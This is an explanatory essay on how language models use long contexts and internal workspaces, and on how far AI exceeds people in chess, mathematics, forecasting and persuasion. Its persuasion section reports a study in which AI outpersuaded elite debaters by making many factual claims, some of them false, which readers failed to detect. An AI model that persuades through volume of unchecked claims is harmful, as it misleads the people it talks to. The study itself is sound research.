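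A transformer uses its window through attention. At each token, the network scores every earlier token for relevance. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. The network then takes in information from all the tokens in proportion to these weights. If one relevant token among n tokens scores 10 and all the others score 0, the relevant one has a weight of e^10/(e^10 + n − 1). That is about 0.96 when n is 1,000, but only 0.02 when n is 1,000,000, because the tiny weights of the irrelevant tokens add up to 0.98.

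Training can offset much of this dilution. If the network learned to give the relevant token a score of 17 instead of 10, its weight among a million tokens would return to 0.96. A text a thousand times as long therefore requires a lead only about seven points larger. A network also has many attention heads, which are separate copies of the mechanism with their own scores. One head can pick out a company's name while another picks out a date, and heads in later layers can use what earlier ones found.

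A larger lead over irrelevant text doesn't help when the wrong tokens closely resemble the right one. Suppose a medical record contains 400 blood pressure readings, and the latest scores 2 points higher than each of the others. Its attention weight is e²/(e² + 399), or about 0.02, even if the rest of the record scores too low to have any effect. With only three readings, the weight would be 0.79. This is a form of interference, and it depends more on the number of similar items than on the length of the text.

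A longer window also leaves the network's internal state at each token the same size. Whatever the attention heads retrieve at a given token has to go into one list of numbers, which is the same length whether the window holds a thousand tokens or a million. The model can spread its work over many tokens, but a larger window gives it no extra room to combine information at any one of them.

### Finding a single fact

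Early models with long windows often failed to find even one fact. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues placed the document that answered a question among others that didn't, and varied its position. They also asked models to find the value paired with a given label in a long list. According to a summary in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), models did best when the information was near the beginning or end and worst when it was in the middle. None of the models tested did equally well at every position.

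Later tests suggest that language models do not always show this pattern. *HELMET* (2024) put the relevant item at six evenly spaced depths in texts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the item was near the end, but in long inputs they often did better when it was in the middle than at the beginning.

*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) argues that models lose information in the middle of long texts because their training data did too little to teach them that a crucial fact could be anywhere. The researchers generated questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some answers depended on a single segment of about 128 tokens, and others on combining two or more segments. After training on these questions, a seven-billion-parameter model lost much less of this information. Since the researchers changed the training data and not the model's size, the original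 failure can't have come from a lack of capacity.

### Confusing old information with new

Interference has been harder to remove. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) borrowed a method psychologists use to study how earlier memories disrupt later ones. They gave models a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform". The value for visual art might be Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to other categories mixed in. At the end, the model had to give the latest value in each category. The number of updates per category ranged from 3 to 400, so the longest streams contained 18,400 entries.

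Every model became less accurate as the updates accumulated, losing roughly the same amount of accuracy each time the number of updates doubled. Going from 3 to 400 updates is about seven doublings, so a model whose accuracy fell steadily from 100 per cent to zero over that range would lose about 14 percentage points per doubling. The medium-sized and large models started with perfect scores. At 400 updates, the large ones were still fairly accurate, but all the medium-sized ones except one had dropped to zero. The wrong answers were typically earlier values from the same category.

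Accuracy fell in the same way when Wang and Sun kept the length of the text constant and varied only the amount of interfering information, so length was not the main cause. Larger models resisted interference better, but context window length made no significant difference. Telling the models to ignore or forget the earlier values barely helped.

Wang and Sun contrast this with research on people, in which added interference does less and less harm after a certain point, apparently because people detach old associations before storing new ones. But a person would need paper to keep track of 46 current values, crossing out each old value and writing the new one. A model could similarly keep a running table or write a short program to find the last entry in each category. The test measures what the network can do unaided, so its results don't show that an AI system with ordinary tools would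 fail. Even so, OpenAI had found by 2025 that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, did little better than others at retrieving one of several similar items.

Newer models have improved at related tasks. In a test called MRCR, a model must reproduce the answer to one of several nearly identical requests in a long conversation. According to UD (2026), a Hong Kong technology company, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78.3 per cent on the second version of this test with a million tokens of text. This is the developer's own figure, reported secondhand, and Anthropic has released several stronger models since. The score suggests that a model from early 2026 could usually tell similar passages apart across 2,500 pages, but still made many mistakes. *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's guidance for software developers, also points to advice on "why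 long contexts degrade".

### Combining what the model finds

Reasoning usually requires several facts together, so a small chance of missing each one becomes a larger chance of missing at least one. If a model finds each fact 95 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, it will find all ten facts that a question requires only about 60 per cent of the time. Even when it finds them all, it still has to draw the right conclusion from them.

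*Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* studied questions that require a model to combine information from several documents. For example, one document might name a film's director and another might give the director's birthplace. How well models answered depended on the distance between the documents as well as their distance from the beginning and end of the text. A test that hides one fact in a long text would miss the effect of the distance between documents.

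The tests suggest that models have improved most at finding a single distinctive fact, and that much of this improvement came from better training. Their tendency to confuse similar items has decreased less. How much trouble they still have combining facts is less clear, because the test of several documents dates from 2024 and models have improved greatly since. But even a perfect score on such a test wouldn't show how many facts a model can use in one step, since the model could combine them two at a time.

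### A small shared store inside the models

Examining a model's internal activity is a more direct way to find out how much it uses at once. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They drew on global workspace theory, in which the brain runs many specialised processes outside awareness and has a small shared store that broadcasts selected contents to them. People can talk about what is in this store and reason with it. The researchers looked for something that works the same way in language models, and took no position on whether the models have experiences.

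To find what a model is ready to say, the researchers measured how a small change in the network's activity would affect the model's chance of producing each token in its vocabulary, immediately or later. Averaging these measurements over 1,000 prompts gave them a pattern of activity for each token. They call these patterns the J-space when only a few are active together. The name comes from the Jacobian, which in mathematics measures how changes in inputs affect outputs.

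The patterns mattered in reasoning as well as speech. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider without mentioning it. The pattern for "spider" became active in the middle layers. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

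Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the ten most active patterns at each token. At the strongest setting, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the two-step questions right, but did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions and on judging whether a text was positive or negative. Suppression also harmed its performance on mathematical problems much less when it wrote out its working. This is direct evidence that writing reduces how much a model has to keep in an internal store.

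### How much the store can hold

The J-space accounts for less than 10 per cent of the variation in a model's activity. In the middle layers, about 25 of its patterns are typically active at once, but they don't represent 25 separate ideas. For example, after the model had read only the word "shark", the patterns for "whale", "fish" and "ocean" were active too.

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many separate ideas were active in the model at once by giving it lists of 80 words and checking which words were active at each comma. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read were active at a time, and this number stayed the same as the list went on. Those six were spread across many layers, and any single layer contained only one or two. When all the words came from one category, such as animals, nearly the whole list became active after the first few words, including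 animals the model had not reached yet. The model was apparently representing the category as a single chunk. When the list changed to a new category, the old words stopped being active within a few items.

The models also had some trouble doing two things at once. When the researchers asked a model to copy a sentence while thinking about both citrus fruits and farm animals, it did so with little difficulty. When they replaced the farm animals with calculating 3² − 2, the two extra tasks mostly appeared at different tokens. In trials of this type, the answer to the calculation became strongly active 72 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent when the calculation was the only extra task.

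Six unrelated words is close to the roughly four items that people can hold. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory for the brain, wrote one of the invited responses in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They note that 25 active concepts is well above most estimates for people, but suspect the figure is inflated because several patterns could describe one object or scene. They regard the word-list results as evidence that the model holds a small number of coherent ideas at once. They say it is still unclear whether the model's limits are similar to human ones.

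In another response, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues doubt that the number of active patterns reliably measures capacity. The method detects only concepts whose name is a single token, so it may miss many others that the model is using. This is a serious objection to any exact figure. It matters less for the word lists, where the researchers knew which concepts to look for, although the model could have been representing other concepts related to the list at the same time.

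The list experiment also didn't require the model to remember anything. A person in a memory test tries to keep the words in mind because they will soon be gone. The model can use attention to retrieve any earlier word when it needs one, so it has little need to keep them all active. It may therefore be able to keep more active than the six it did in this experiment. A better test would give the model a problem that requires it to use ten unrelated things in a single step, and measure how its accuracy changes as that number increases.

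### Does every reasoner need a small workspace?

Nobody designed this store. Gurnee and colleagues found it in a model trained only to predict text, not yet to act as an assistant. Neel Nanda, who leads a Google DeepMind team that studies how language models work internally, replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model from a different developer. He accepts that models have some store of this kind but is not convinced by all the more detailed claims about its properties.

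Nanda also explains why training might produce one. Many parts of a network may detect that a text is about basketball, and many others may be able to use that fact, so it is efficient for all of them to represent basketball in the same way. Sharing representations between tasks is efficient in a similar way.

This is a good reason for a reasoning system to have a shared store, but it doesn't explain why the store should be small. Interference might explain that, if having too many active concepts made it hard to keep track of which belong together, as in the binding problem. If so, a small store would reflect a trade-off that both people and machines face. Training could have produced a larger store and apparently didn't, which is some evidence for such a trade-off, by the same reasoning as the evolutionary optimality challenge.

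The evidence is far from showing that every reasoner needs a small store. Claude and Qwen are both transformers trained largely on human writing, so they may share the limit because of their design or because they learned from people who think about a few things at a time. They also produce one token at a time, which may favour concentrating on one topic. Training finds a solution that works, but it may not be the best one. To find out whether a small store is better, researchers would have to build models with stores of different sizes, train them equally well and compare how they reason.

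People may also permanently lose part of an idea when it leaves working memory. Models don't have this limitation, because the earlier text and the internal activity that went with it remain available through attention after a concept leaves the workspace. A model can therefore return to an idea from 100,000 tokens earlier, provided that something triggers the retrieval and the model can distinguish that idea from similar ones.

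### Larger windows or better training?

A larger window helps most when the relevant material didn't fit before. A model that can process only 500 pages at a time can't reliably tell a lawyer whether two clauses in a 1,000-page contract conflict, unless the lawyer or the software first selects the right pages. In Anthropic's *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, one customer says that enlarging the window from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens made its system more efficient and used fewer tokens overall. Anthropic chose that testimonial to promote the product, but the claim is plausible because a system with a small window has to keep summarising its earlier work and may have to repeat what the summaries leave out.

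A million-token window gives no direct advantage on a hard problem that fits on one page. A page is about 400 tokens, so a typical logic puzzle fits entirely within even GPT-3's window. If later models solve such puzzles much better, it can't be because more of the puzzle fits in their windows.

The window can still help indirectly by giving the model room to write. Anthropic counts the model's chain of thought towards the window, and *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a maximum output of 128,000 tokens, about 64 times GPT-3's entire window. But a model also has to learn in training to use that space well, by breaking a problem into steps and noticing its mistakes. Once the model has enough room for its working, a larger window doesn't help further.

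The two effects are hard to measure separately because developers tend to change the window, the training data and the size of the model at the same time. Testers could give one model the same problems with different limits on its window, and then compare models that have equal windows but different training. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 would suit the first test because it has a window of 500,000 tokens in the chat service and a million through the interface for programmers. Without such a comparison, nobody can reliably estimate how much larger windows have improved reasoning.

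The available evidence suggests that training and model size are the main causes of better reasoning. New training data made a model better at using the middle of a text without making the model larger, and the number of parameters predicted resistance to interference while the length of the window did not. Larger windows have let models work on much more material and write much longer solutions, but there is little evidence that they let models combine more ideas in a single step. Language models therefore don't yet show how well a mind would reason if it could hold forty ideas at once instead of four.

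## How far machines exceed people in chess, mathematics, forecasting and persuasion

Machines already lack several human limits. They calculate faster than people, keep exact records and can make thousands of attempts at a problem, even if they don't yet combine many more ideas in a single step than people do. If those limits hold human reasoning back, machines should be well ahead at tasks that require reasoning, and at some tasks they are. But we can't tell from the size of a machine's lead whether it wins because it is faster, because it trained on more examples than anyone could see in a lifetime, or because it judges better.

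### What a chess rating measures

The margin is easiest to measure in chess, where players have numerical ratings. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 0.76, a 400-point lead gives 0.91 and an 800-point lead gives 0.99. A score of 0.99 is equivalent to 98 wins and two draws in a hundred games.

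Magnus Carlsen reached the highest rating of any human player, 2882, in 2014. Lists that rank chess programs put the best of them at around 3,600. If both ratings were on the same scale, the program would score about 98 per cent against Carlsen at his peak.

A chess rating only compares players who meet each other, directly or through common opponents. Adding 500 points to every program's rating would not change any prediction about games between programs, and programs rarely play rated games against top human players. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) report in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* that their neural network earned a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs on the same site. If both ratings were on a single scale, the network would be expected to score 97 per cent against itself.

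Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. People often resign when they are losing badly, but programs play on, and the network is clumsy at finishing games it has almost won. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Since few people on Lichess play against programs, the two sets of ratings may not be comparable.

The best chess programs clearly beat the best people, but a margin of 700 or 800 rating points is only a rough estimate. Ratings are also a poor measure of how much better a mind could get at chess, because very strong programs draw most of their games unless the organisers choose openings that favour one side. A perfect player that won ten games in a hundred against the best program and drew the rest would score 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 rating points.

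### Searching ahead and judging a position

Most chess programs search through possible sequences of moves and evaluate the resulting positions. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a network could play without search. They took positions from ten million human games and had Stockfish 16, one of the strongest chess programs, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without working through the opponent's replies.

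The network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which required the whole correct sequence of moves. Only 1.3 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in its training data, so it can't have memorised most of the answers. It earned a grandmaster-level rating against people, but in fast games, which give people little time to think.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between programs, some of which played both with and without search. The table gives their ratings. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against themselves, searched using 400 simulations per move.

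| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2299 | not tested |
| Stockfish 16 (0.05 seconds per legal move) | not tested | 2711 |

AlphaZero and Leela can play very strong chess on judgement alone, but search added 478 Elo points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela. With search, each program should therefore score 93 or 94 per cent against the same program without it.

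The network learned its judgement from searches that Stockfish had already done, so its success doesn't rule out speed as the main reason machines are so good at chess. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) describes this as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. Stockfish made 15.3 billion estimates, equivalent to 8,864 days of continuous computing. A person studying one estimate per second without sleeping would need about 485 years. AlphaZero learned from 44 million games, which would take someone playing 20 games a day about 6,000 years.

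So speed explains much of the margin even when a program doesn't search during the game, because fast computation gave it far more experience than any person can have. Storage also helps, since a network with 9 million parameters reached a rating of only 2025 after training on the same games. But unlike a human player, the large network works only from the current position, with no memory of earlier moves, so when it has several ways to win it may switch between them and let the opponent escape. Ruoss and colleagues dealt with this by letting Stockfish choose the move when the game was nearly won, so the network had a little help from search.

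### Mathematical problems with checkable answers

Machines have caught up much more recently in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI, each with an answer that a program can check. When the research organisation Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of problems across all levels of FrontierMath. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected version and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

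The corrections can't explain most of this improvement. Even if errors had made 42 per cent of the original problems impossible to get right, a perfect model could still have scored 58 per cent. But a nearly perfect score doesn't show how far the model exceeds mathematicians, because scores on the test can barely rise any further. Part of the model's advantage is breadth, since the problems come from many branches of mathematics and nobody has time to master them all. A full comparison would also need to include how many attempts each answer took and how much the computing cost.

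Broad knowledge can look like original reasoning. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many still open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten of them. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks the problems, replied that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. Finding them was useful, and hard for a person who can't read everything, but the proofs were not new.

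Models have since produced results that appear to be new. In 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. On 6 October the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. Many come with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. The check rules out nearly all errors of logic, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, so it is too early to count all 722 as established.

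When answers are easy to check, a machine can also succeed by trying many times. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 300 attempts is about 95 per cent. A mathematician who spent a month on each attempt would need 25 years to make that many. A machine that finds a proof this way has an advantage over people, even if its judgement on any single attempt is no better than theirs.

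### Research without an answer key

Making many attempts helps much less when it is hard to tell which one succeeded. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that can use a computer and run experiments, on two questions of this kind. The questions came from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional computing power for experiments and full access to the web. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

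The agents did all the engineering without help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashed machines and wrote up their results. Kirgis and colleagues had asked 11 collaborators for predictions, and nine had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The agents' research judgement was much worse. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of tests too small to be informative. One agent tried a few signals inside a model and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults before the human reviewers did, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning their experiments.

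More speed would probably not have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Their bottleneck was deciding what to try and when to start again. Faster engineering helps little if most of the difficulty lies elsewhere, by analogy with Amdahl's law.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they had spent months on their own approach to the same question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but developers have released stronger models since. Two of the researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, had also argued publicly that AI will be less transformative than many people expect. However, the reviewers described specific faults and published their reviews so that other experts could judge them.

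### Are most tasks like chess?

Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the argument from human limits in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that people have important limits, notably speed, and say this is why machines dominate chess. But they argue that most work doesn't require fast calculation or reactions. Where it does, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, they say engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

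In many other tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a high "irreducible error", which comes from noise that no mind could predict, and they think people are already close to that limit. In the slides of a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan puts chess under computational limits, writing under intrinsic limits and medical research under limits of knowledge. A faster machine can get past a computational limit, but nobody can learn whether a drug works over ten years just by thinking. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published later in 2025, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design.

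Their essay makes two testable predictions. The first is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, "particularly teams of humans and especially if augmented with simple automated tools". The second is that it will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They admit that the predictions must allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration in forecasting and limited patience in persuasion. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, the events they call 70 per cent likely happen about 70 per cent of the time.

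### How much room is there in forecasting?

A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the average score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first part is the irreducible error, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for an event with a 70 per cent chance. Someone who says 60 per cent adds only 0.01, for a total of 0.22. Even a perfect forecaster would barely beat this person, which is the situation Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind.

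However, the irreducible part of forecasting error depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose that half the events people rate at 70 per cent actually have a 95 per cent chance of happening, and the other half have a 45 per cent chance. A forecaster who can tell the two kinds apart will average a Brier score of about 0.15 instead of 0.21. To someone who can't, the difference looks like chance. We therefore can't work out how much forecasts could improve just from how often the best people are wrong.

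Direct comparisons suggest that machines were close to expert level in forecasting by 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute found that language models had overtaken the typical member of the public but still trailed superforecasters, who repeatedly finish near the top of forecasting tournaments, by about 20 per cent. The institute extended the trend in a straight line and projected that models would match superforecasters by about mid-2027.

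AI systems have also entered the seasonal cups that the forecasting website Metaculus runs for the public. One from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, and an AI system has since won a cup. These results suggest that people can be beaten at forecasting, but a single win is weak evidence of a meaningful lead over the best teams. If one forecaster is better than a rival by 0.01 per question on average, and the gap between their scores varies by about 0.1 from one question to the next, the better forecaster will still finish behind in about a quarter of 50-question contests.

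A win could also come more from frequent updating than from good judgement. Metaculus scores forecasts over the whole time a question is open, so a program that reviews every question daily has an advantage over a person who checks the news once a week. A fairer test of judgement would give people and machines the same information and ask both for a single forecast at the same time.

### Limits to prediction

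Some things are hard for any mind to predict. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017) discusses the argument that this makes high intelligence much less useful than it sounds. Small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of the present grow over time, and for many kinds of prediction, looking further ahead requires exponentially more measurements.

Suppose the error in a temperature forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is useless once the error reaches 8 degrees. If the error starts at e degrees, the forecast is useful for

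T = 2 × log₂(8/e) days

If a forecast starts with an error of a quarter of a degree that doubles every two days, the error reaches 8 degrees after ten days and the forecast is no longer useful. Measurements ten times as accurate would add only 6.6 days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would add about 20. A larger working memory or a faster brain would not change these figures, because the limit comes from the measurements.

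Sotala replies that even if such a limit exists, people aren't necessarily close to it. In the example, someone with a poor understanding of the weather might forecast only three days ahead, while a better mind could forecast much further from the same measurements. He also cites the psychologist James Shanteau, who found in 1992 that weather forecasters and chess masters perform well, while stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. Good performance was more common in fields where similar tasks recur and experts soon find out whether they were right. If people forecast politics badly because they get too little feedback, they may be a long way from the limit. A machine could study far more past cases than a person could, though the historical record contains only a few examples of some events.

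A long period without progress is also weak evidence that people have reached a limit. For years, the best computer programs for predicting protein shapes scored around 40 out of 100 on the hardest cases in a regular international competition. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Speed alone can't explain the jump, because the earlier methods also ran on computers. AlphaFold 2 had learned a better method from known protein structures.

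Speed has some value even in tasks where nobody can predict far ahead, because a fast mind can sometimes respond to changes as they happen. A driver on an icy road doesn't have to predict where the car will be in a minute if they can correct the steering quickly enough.

### Persuasion at human speed

Persuasion is the area where researchers have most directly tested whether machines lead because they lack a human limit. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with that of people who had chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

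| Persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
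| AI systems (first two experiments) | | | 13.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, and the best of them could win £1,000. Their coaching involved practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The apparent gain from coaching was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

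The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI systems write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long to send them. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated zero, with a margin of error of less than two points either way.

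This is unusually good evidence that the AI was more persuasive because it could deliver more material. When it was prevented from doing so, it was no better than an excellent human debater. The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the restricted one. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Readers were also poor at spotting false claims. An AI can therefore be much more persuasive than people without reasoning better than they do.

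People may have been limited by how fast they could type rather than how well they could think. Fifty-four words in 95 seconds is about 34 words a minute. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute could say nearly 240 words in that time, not far short of the AI's 294. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results apply to text, and that people might do better or worse in speech or face to face.

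In the fourth experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity increased them by 6.6 pence. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. In the experiments on opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4.

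These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's broader view that people are near the limit in persuasion and that speed rarely matters outside tasks like chess. Speed mattered a great deal in these conversations, and text messages are a much more common setting than a nuclear control room. The results don't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion, which concerns people acting against their own self-interest. Their essay criticised an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often donate voluntarily. The same objection applies to a £1 donation.

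### People working with machines

Narayanan and Kapoor would also object to comparing machines with unaided people. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help. Comparing AI with people who use it is reasonable if the question is who will have power, because a company or an army will use AI along with its staff. But we can't use that comparison to judge whether an engineered mind reasons better than a human one. Someone who copies a chess program's moves plays exactly as well as the program, so by this standard a machine could never be ahead.

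A fairer comparison of minds gives people tools that don't do the reasoning for them, such as paper, a calculator and a search engine. A separate test can show whether a person with AI does better than AI alone. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that in chess the person can hardly do better than accept the machine's choice. But in AI research, an expert could probably have helped the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study a great deal by telling them to abandon a bad experiment.

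Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, and their debaters couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A debater who could paste in prepared paragraphs would deliver facts much faster. The AI's lead disappeared at human speed, so this simple tool might remove much of it, but the experiments didn't test this.
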